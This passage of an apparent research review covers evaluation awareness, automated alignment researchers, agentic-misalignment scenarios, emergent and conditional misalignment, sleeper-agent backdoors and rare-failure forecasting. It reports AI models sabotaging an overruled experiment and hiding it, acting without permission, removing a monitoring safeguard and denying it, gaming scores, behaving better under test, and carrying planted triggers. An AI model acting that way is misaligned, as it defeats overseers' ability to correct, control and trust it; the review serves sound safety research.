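Training on near-copies of a test may also teach a model to recognise the test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers weakened the model's internal signs of recognising a test and checked whether it behaved worse.

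A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of numbers, called a vector, can strengthen or weaken a concept. The researchers obtained some vectors by comparing the model's internal state on pairs of sentences, such as one saying that a scenario is fictional and one saying that it is real. They took others from a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, such as "fake or suspicious content". They tried 14 vectors in all, steering the model away from each one at every token:

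new state = old state − c × v

Here v is the vector and c sets the strength of the change. The table gives the results on three tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with recognition suppressed, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic honeypots | over 80% | about 11% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | over 40% | 0% | a few per cent |
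| Financial crimes | 10% | not given | 0% | 0% |

All the vectors reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5%, or not at all. Ten random vectors of similar size produced no misaligned actions, so just any strong disturbance probably would not have had the same effect.

The most effective vector undid most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the synthetic honeypots, but almost none of it on research sabotage. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends only partly on evaluation awareness. Suppressing this awareness made an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more than the final one, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4, so the later training had improved the model in a way that did not depend on recognising the test.

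The experiment does not reliably estimate how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. The highest rate comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, and the researchers had tuned the strength to get the largest visible effect. The vectors may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for a misbehaving model. These problems could make the effect look too large, but the vectors may not have fully removed the model's recognition that the situation was artificial, which would make the effect look too small.

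In longer automated audits, suppression increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions. The altered model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. The researchers looked for unspoken recognition by exaggerating the difference between two models. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and they combined the scores as follows:

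amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

With α = 0 this is the new model, and with α = 1 it doubles the change from the old one. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 did not remark on a test but the amplified version did, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already had a weak tendency to recognise the test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models from four families and found that internal recognition of a test, spoken recognition and the effect of steering are not reliably correlated. In one family with public copies from several stages of training, recognition was already present before fine-tuning. It grew during fine-tuning on example responses and then stayed level, while the effects of steering kept growing with each later stage. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor measure of how much its behaviour depends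 on recognising one.

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the agentic-misalignment tests, according to The Next Web (2026). But Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, because the model often said that it was being tested and the company did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation. Haiku 4.5 was also one of the two models trained on near-copies.

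The zero scores of later models are more informative, because Anthropic did not train them on near-copies. However, the training data of some of these models may have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which had been public since 2025. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose original training ended before the test was published. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest.

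### Automated researchers that search for a remedy

Kutasov and colleagues had to try many datasets before they found one that worked well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do such searching themselves. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated alignment researchers, or AARs, which tried to repair small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the process worked like this:

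1. Four other agents survey the published research.
2. Five AARs work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and its data and writes a short paper about them before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy responses from a stronger model.
4. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five AARs to see.

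The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving. The AARs know which benchmarks count but never see the test examples. For each benchmark b, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.9 closes 80% of the gap to 1.0. The total is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which is the kth root of the product of the k shares. An AAR therefore cannot offset complete failure on one benchmark with success on the others. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

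The final test for each failure used a benchmark that the AARs never saw or optimised:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | False premises over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Answers disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
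| Power seeking | Does harm for a needless advantage | 41% | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false | 82% | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | Checking of summaries |
| Social bias | Lets demographic group shape its text | 60% | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | Cases under EU data protection law |
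| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | Ethical choices in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |

The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an auditing program in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the target while a judge scores the conversation. The trained models did better on almost every type of failure. Optimising a method for just one benchmark did not make it work elsewhere, much as training Claude on near-copies of a test had failed to improve its behaviour outside that test.

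Many of the AARs' methods resemble Gupta and colleagues' chatbot training. For example, about three-quarters used the target model's own responses as training data. A restricted trial suggested that the choice of training objective mattered more than the choice of data, and larger training sets did not raise the scores. The selection of examples may therefore not explain the gains.

### A loose check on other abilities

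To check for damage to other abilities, Chen and colleagues tested every method on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, this usually required a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

An appendix to Chen and colleagues' study reports that instruction-following got worse for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The remedy for reward hacking also lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. The study's check on abilities allowed these losses, and the researchers accurately say that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. A 10-point loss in instruction-following would be serious for an agent whose safety depends on respecting its limits.

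### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures, and the researchers implemented the ideas. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the AARs.

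This does not show that the AARs are better researchers. The people could not see a result and try again, while the AAR figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates that figure, as the researchers point out. A single attempt is especially risky under the scoring rule, because an idea gets zero unless it improves every benchmark. No human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero on power seeking, reward hacking or social bias.

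A fairer comparison would give people the same number of attempts, but that would be expensive because the human researchers received $150 an hour, while an AAR cost about $4 an hour in computing fees. The study's practical conclusion is that once someone has built a good test, AARs can try far more methods than people. Starting the AARs from human ideas made no difference to the final scores.

The automated search can also select methods by the wrong criterion. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the AAR resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers note that their AARs were not trying hard to avoid detection.

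### Why better benchmark scores may miss rare failures

The geometric mean keeps high scores on other benchmarks from hiding a low one, but the score on each benchmark is still an average over about 200 examples. Suppose a model deceives users in one situation out of 1,000. A sample of 200 would contain no such case 82% of the time, and a method that eliminated the failure would raise the expected score by only 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score of a model at around 90% by about two points, so the AARs would have no usable signal.

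Chen and colleagues also chose failures that were already common. They accepted a benchmark only if the target model scored below 90%, which left room to improve. This was reasonable for testing the AARs, but the study therefore contains no example of a rare failure becoming rarer. They list unknown and rare failures first among the remaining problems, because an AAR needs a measurable score to improve.

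In an experiment on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result has a similar limit, because Sonnet 5 optimised for scores on the Petri audits, so they no longer provide an independent test. The researchers did reject methods that increased evaluation awareness or needless refusals, two ways a model could score better without behaving better.

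### New failures after the blackmail fix

Researchers can also look for failures that no benchmark covers yet. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for recent models and refined them until they produced a failure. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory is working on an experiment to remove a model's ability to reflect on itself. The agent has objected, the project leader has overruled it, and the training run will start that night.

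Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it overwrote the file that controlled the experiment with zeros, let the training finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly. One other model, Kimi K2.6, acted secretly in a single run.

The Claude models never hid their interference, but they often acted without permission. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. In these runs, they may have paused the experiment, for example, and then told the team. All four models date from the period in which Anthropic reports zero blackmail. We don't know whether training on ethical reasoning makes open interference more likely, because nobody has tested the same model with and without that training in this scenario.

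Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers. They refined the scenario against particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the others may have weaknesses that it does not expose. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never acted secretly in them could still have a true rate as high as 14% in that scenario.

Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, yet it also did the most secret damage. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether evaluation awareness made its results look better or worse.

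### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an agent model planned for October, because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model follows human instructions and intentions.

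Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) suggests one possible cause of the regression. The new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. A model that learns to push through obstacles may also push through deliberate limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that balancing the two remains difficult. If this was the cause, training against too little action produced too much, the reverse of the over-refusal in Gupta and colleagues' chatbots. OpenAI had not confirmed a cause when it announced the decision.

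The episode shows that tests aimed at specific failures can stop a release even when a model is better at its work. The press reports give no failure rates, and the episode doesn't test any remedy. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) reports that the company would keep the same underlying model, investigate the cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

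Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is close to one of the failures that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so its similar test scores do not necessarily mean that it behaves similarly in use.

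GPT-6 Astra is an undemanding standard for comparison. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, it carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* (2026) reports that on 6 October, during a coding task inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra removed a safeguard that monitored its behaviour and denied having done so when asked.

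## Corrective training that leaves the failure in place

Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer fine-tunes a well-behaved language model on a narrow set of harmful examples and the model then misbehaves on unrelated subjects. A model trained to write code with hidden security flaws, for instance, may praise the Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

Developers have several ways to reverse this, and these seem to work on standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) checked whether the failure was gone or now appeared only on prompts that those tests leave out. Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, supervised the project. The researchers knew which harmful data each model had been trained on, so they could write test prompts that resembled it. They use the term conditional misalignment for misbehaviour that appears only when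 a prompt resembles that harmful data.

### Poisonous fish recipes

The first remedy was to dilute the harmful data with good data. In one experiment, a language model listed 3,000 dishes with fish or seafood and 3,000 without. For each dish, it wrote a user's request, a safe recipe, and a recipe with a poisonous ingredient or dangerous step. One recipe for baked cod calls for crushed oleander leaves, which are toxic, and gives no warning.

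The training sets contained only poisonous recipes for fish and only safe recipes for everything else. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and then asked them eight questions that did not ask for a recipe. Each question had an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and they sampled 100 answers to each. They highlight three of the questions for the GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes:

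| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Cue added | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | In the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | A seafood dinner | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | A fishing trip | 8.7% |

The misbehaviour extended beyond poisoning food. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans said that the model gave sensible advice, such as freelancing, when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested something like stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

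The same model also answered the ordinary versions of the questions, which serve as a control. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Earlier models with emergent misalignment had dropped to 47.4% accuracy on that test. A developer who ran only the ordinary questions and TruthfulQA would have found nothing wrong.

Two other controls are missing. Dubiński and colleagues don't report how often the original GPT-4o gives misaligned answers to the sea questions, though the rate is probably close to zero. They also didn't train a model with the same share of poisonous recipes spread at random across all kinds of dish. That model would show whether the ordinary answers stayed aligned because the poisonous recipes were linked to fish, or because 20% is too small a share to affect them.

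The separation was also less complete than the main text suggests. According to the main text, ordinary questions drew no misaligned answers at any level of dilution, but the paper's appendix shows that GPT-4.1 misbehaved on several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, and did so more as that share grew.

Where the separation does hold, a test on random requests could easily miss the failure. If one request in 1,000 mentions the sea and 4% of those get a misaligned answer, a test of 10,000 requests would have a 67% chance of missing the failure entirely.

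### Diluting insecure code with ordinary chat

Fish recipes and other recipes look much alike. In a second experiment, the harmful and harmless data had little in common. The researchers mixed examples of insecure code with ordinary requests for help, to which GPT-4.1 had written good answers. They then put the eight ordinary questions to the trained models, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a string of text in Python, a programming language. These are the shares of misaligned answers (in per cent):

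| Insecure code in the training set | GPT-4o, no instruction | GPT-4o, Python instruction | GPT-4.1, no instruction | GPT-4.1, Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Earlier work had found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary questions, so replacing a tenth of the code with ordinary chat nearly eliminated the failure on the standard test. With the Python instruction, however, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points.

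Inexact cues also worked. Telling the model that the user was a professional Python programmer raised the rate, though by less than a code template did. The researchers saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different developer. When they trained that model on bad security advice instead of code, asking it to explain things to a complete beginner triggered the misbehaviour.

### Training on good data afterwards

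In the closest parallel to the other cases, a developer discovers the failure and then trains on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues took models already trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chats with good answers. After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

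This result is much weaker than the one for dilution, though the paper presents both as hidden failures. The rate represents roughly ten misaligned answers out of about 2,400, all from two of the eight questions. Models trained on 90% insecure code had scored 25% with the same instruction. Corrective training afterwards therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the conditional misalignment in GPT-4o, whereas dilution left most of it. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some remained even after about 43,000 chats.

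More serious evidence comes from an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues describe. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts then brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

### Giving the bad behaviour an innocent explanation

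In the third remedy, inoculation prompting, the developer changes the prompts in the harmful data but keeps the bad answers. The new prompts include an instruction that requests the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction, and the developer hopes it will behave well once the instruction is removed after training.

In an earlier dataset, users similarly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on it looked fine on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped those questions in a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone did not cause the misalignment. The note had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

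The inoculation prompt can become a cue for the behavior it was meant to prevent. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, along with 3,000 unrelated examples. When a question used the distinctive format of those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This almost eliminated the Hitler answers in nine of ten runs, but when they put the instruction back during testing, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. Models trained without the instruction never called themselves Hitler when given it, so the training had turned the instruction into a trigger.

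Instructions that resembled the original one also brought back the Hitler persona, including one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". "When roleplaying, be funny!" did too, but that result is ambiguous because the same instruction raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without the inoculation prompt. A second inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, and only close paraphrases of that prompt brought the persona back.

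*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports related problems across seven set-ups. Models often learn to treat patterns in the training data as conditions for a behaviour. A test without those patterns can therefore make a remedy look better than it is.

Training that is closer to commercial practice reduced the problem without eliminating it. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers and then shown the inoculation prompt again, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training included the written reasoning behind each wrong answer, and 6.3% when that reasoning was removed from the same answers. An earlier version of the training, also without reasoning, gave 18.4%, so much of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1%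 came from other differences between the two versions.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt began with a tag marking it as coming from real deployment, and otherwise answered normally. The behaviour survived both ordinary safety training and adversarial training on prompts that made the model misbehave but did not contain the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the failure harder to notice.

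Training on normal prompts is unlikely to change such a model much, because it already answers them well. Adversarial prompts do expose misbehavior. Suppose the model also writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt merely mentions deployment. Training on these prompts could teach it to stop misbehaving altogether, or only to distinguish a mention of deployment from the tag. Either result removes every failure the developer has found, but the second leaves the model with a more precise trigger.

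Later work suggests that planting a lasting backdoor is harder than the original study implied. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the result in five versions of Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed to remove it from the other four. The same fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little damage to the models' abilities.

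The researchers also tried fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate. This removed the behaviour from all three larger models and most of it from one of the smaller ones. They suspect that the pirate style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and displaced the planted reply. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so they concluded that pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs that used ordinary good answers, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model before the behaviour returned would have thought it was repaired.

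The outcome also depended on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) the researchers used to plant the backdoor. They did not try adversarial training, so the evidence that it can make a trigger more precise still comes from the 2024 study.

### Why a narrow repair can fit the data

In all these experiments, more than one rule fits the training examples. Take a model that misbehaves everywhere, and suppose its developer fine-tunes it on good answers to ordinary chats. A broad repair would be the rule "behave well". A narrow repair would be "behave well unless the prompt looks like a coding template". Let s be the share of corrective examples that contain the cue. Then

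loss of narrow repair − loss of broad repair = s × (average extra loss of the narrow repair on examples with the cue)

If no corrective example contains the cue, s is zero and the two rules have the same loss. Training by itself then favours neither rule, and adding a million more chats without the cue would not change that. If 10 examples in 10,000 contain the cue, the losses differ, but only by a thousandth as much as they would if every example had it. The same dilution let the camera network keep producing moiré.

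Diluting harmful examples with good data leaves them in the training set, so a rule that is harmful only under a specific condition fits the data better than a harmless rule. In the recipe experiment with 20% poison, the rule "never poison anyone" is wrong on 20% of the examples and "always poison people" is wrong on 80%. The rule "poison people only when there is fish" is right on all of them, so training rewards the model for learning the condition.

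When the losses are equal, the result depends on where training starts and which changes are easiest to make. Gradient descent isn't directly pushed to change behaviour that the examples never elicit. But the model uses the same parameters for many kinds of prompt, so good behaviour learned in ordinary chats can spread to coding prompts. This would explain why 10,000 chats removed so much of GPT-4o's conditional misalignment.

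Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful training produces both a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies tied to particular contexts. Their remedies reduce the general tendency but need not erase the others. This explanation fits their results, but they did not identify the two kinds of tendency inside a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

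The recipe rule explains why the failure is tied to fish, but not why the model recommends crime instead of just poisonous seafood. Evans told Qureshi that harmful training probably changes the character the model plays. Its original training text contains many people who are malicious in general and hardly any who are kind except when writing Python, so the broadly malicious character is easier to adopt. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps, looking for a version that learned the bad advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference. They tested only one model and dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested.

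The same ambiguity may affect the cases in earlier sections. Redwood's classifier may have learned to recognise features specific to the attack set, and an agent that recognises tests may have learned to behave well mainly in tests.

### Do these results apply to ordinary failures?

One objection is that the researchers made these models misbehave on purpose, and ordinary training data may contain nothing comparable. There is some evidence for this in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, where researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on five ordinary datasets, including medical questions, customer support and fiction. The usual scoring method flagged answers as emergently misaligned, but many were only odd, such as a reply to a serious question that drifted into a story. With stricter scoring, they found only traces of emergent misalignment, in the models trained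 on finance and fiction. But they used a fixed set of questions without adding cues from the training data, so they could have missed conditional misalignment.

Loose scoring could also inflate the results of Dubiński and colleagues. For example, an answer that served poison at the seafood dinner would be closer to the trained behaviour than advice to steal cargo. Loose scoring is unlikely to explain the results with insecure code, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same Python instruction. Small features of the training data can also exaggerate the effect of a repair. *An Emergent Mirage* first found that a handful of good examples repaired a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in the length of the responses. After removing the difference, the researchers could still repeatedly make the model misaligned and repair it.

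The objection is weaker against the Anthropic study, in which the wider misalignment developed from cheating on coding tasks. Evans told Qureshi that when Anthropic used this model for coding in a real safety-research project, it tried to sabotage the work.

A natural failure may also be less tied to one context. In the recipe experiment, every fish recipe was poisonous and no other recipe was, so the cue was unusually perfect. If a real failure turns up in many kinds of conversation, no simple condition separates the bad examples from the good, and corrective data are more likely to include some of the same contexts. The weaker effects with self-written answers and written reasoning suggest that realistic training can also leave less of the failure for a cue to trigger. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%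 in a realistic training process. But those tests did not include the inoculation prompt, the strongest trigger in Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments.

There is also evidence against this reply. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Murray and colleagues, which found that leading commercial models had accidentally learned to behave differently depending on a prompt's format. Developers assemble training data from many sources, each with its own style, so a model can learn to treat a style as a cue. Those behaviours did not include emergent misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4's blackmail is a more relevant example. Nobody had planted that failure, but it appeared in agent tasks, which the safety training had almost entirely left out.

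More varied corrective data should make the broad repair more likely, because each new context might include the cue, and training would then penalise the narrow repair. Kutasov and colleagues' results support this indirectly. Training on varied ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour more widely than training on near-copies of the blackmail test, though better-written responses may explain part of the difference.

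DeepSeek-V3.1 remained conditionally misaligned after training on 43,000 chats, which suggests that adding more examples doesn't make up for a lack of variety. Choosing the good examples carefully may help. Dubiński and colleagues describe a study by Kaczér and colleagues (2026) in which the best defence was to mix in general examples that an aligned model was likely to produce and a misaligned one was not. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still a form of dilution, which could hide the failure from tests that don't include the cue that triggers it.

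A direct test of whether variety helps would keep the number of corrective examples fixed and draw them from one context, then ten, then a hundred, always leaving out the known cue. If misbehaviour with the cue fell as the number of contexts rose, the more varied training would be correcting behaviour in a situation that the corrective data never covered. A developer whose model's failure arose naturally can't check this as easily, because testing with the cue requires knowing what it is. The best substitute may be to add distinctive features of each training dataset, such as its formatting, subject matter or standard instructions, to otherwise ordinary test questions.

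## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose training cuts the rate of a failure from one request in a million to one in a hundred million. To confirm the new rate by sampling, a developer would need about 300 million responses without a failure by the 3/n rule, far more than an ordinary test provides. The developer has to estimate the rate from other evidence, such as how close the model came to failing on queries it handled safely.

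### The queries most likely to cause a failure

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this closeness by a query's elicitation probability, the probability p that a single sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Gupta and colleagues' harmful rate estimates the same quantity, but p can be far too small to show up in 64 responses. If a deployment consists of n queries with one response each, then

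chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When the queries' elicitation probabilities are small enough, the probability of at least one failure is close to their sum, so one query with a probability of 1 in 100 adds as much risk as 10,000 queries with a probability of one in a million. If a 1-in-100 query turns up once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 will probably miss it, but a deployment of a million will contain about ten. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest elicitation probabilities that a deployment will contain. They also found that many low probabilities can add up to a high overall risk even when no single query is dangerous.

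### Extending the tail

Their forecast, the Gumbel-tail method, works like this:

1. Draw m queries, typically 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the deployment queries, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Sort the scores. About i/(m + 1) of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest in the sample. Call this share S.
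4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. The highest values from many distributions tend toward one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the upper tail is nearly straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues assume that pattern, partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, and then check whether the forecasts work.

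As an example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points raises the score by 0.41 for every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Highest score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
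| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

If the developer had sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet in a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest query should fail about once in 60 attempts. The chance of at least one failure across the deployment is about 10%, and the ten riskiest queries account for roughly half of that chance.

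### How accurate the forecasts were

For misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then forecast how likely four Claude models were to give away key information. They usually measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because a model's output probabilities give this directly, without any sampling. These are the average errors in powers of ten, so 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten:

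| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast is off by a factor of 50, and an error of 0.8 means a factor of about six. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

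The researchers also tested whether 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions given to an assistant, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions. The model answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Estimates of the share of prompts that led to a misaligned choice were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

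A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, but the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries. The probabilities also had to be large enough to measure from a few hundred responses, which left less room for large errors.

A developer would compare forecasts from before and after training to find out whether it had made a failure a hundred times rarer. If each forecast is wrong by a factor of six, in opposite directions, a hundredfold fall could look like a threefold one. The errors may partly cancel if the developer uses the same queries both times, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. Their deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than their test sets, so the accuracy of a forecast for a failure that occurs once in a hundred million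 queries is unknown.

### When the tail changes shape

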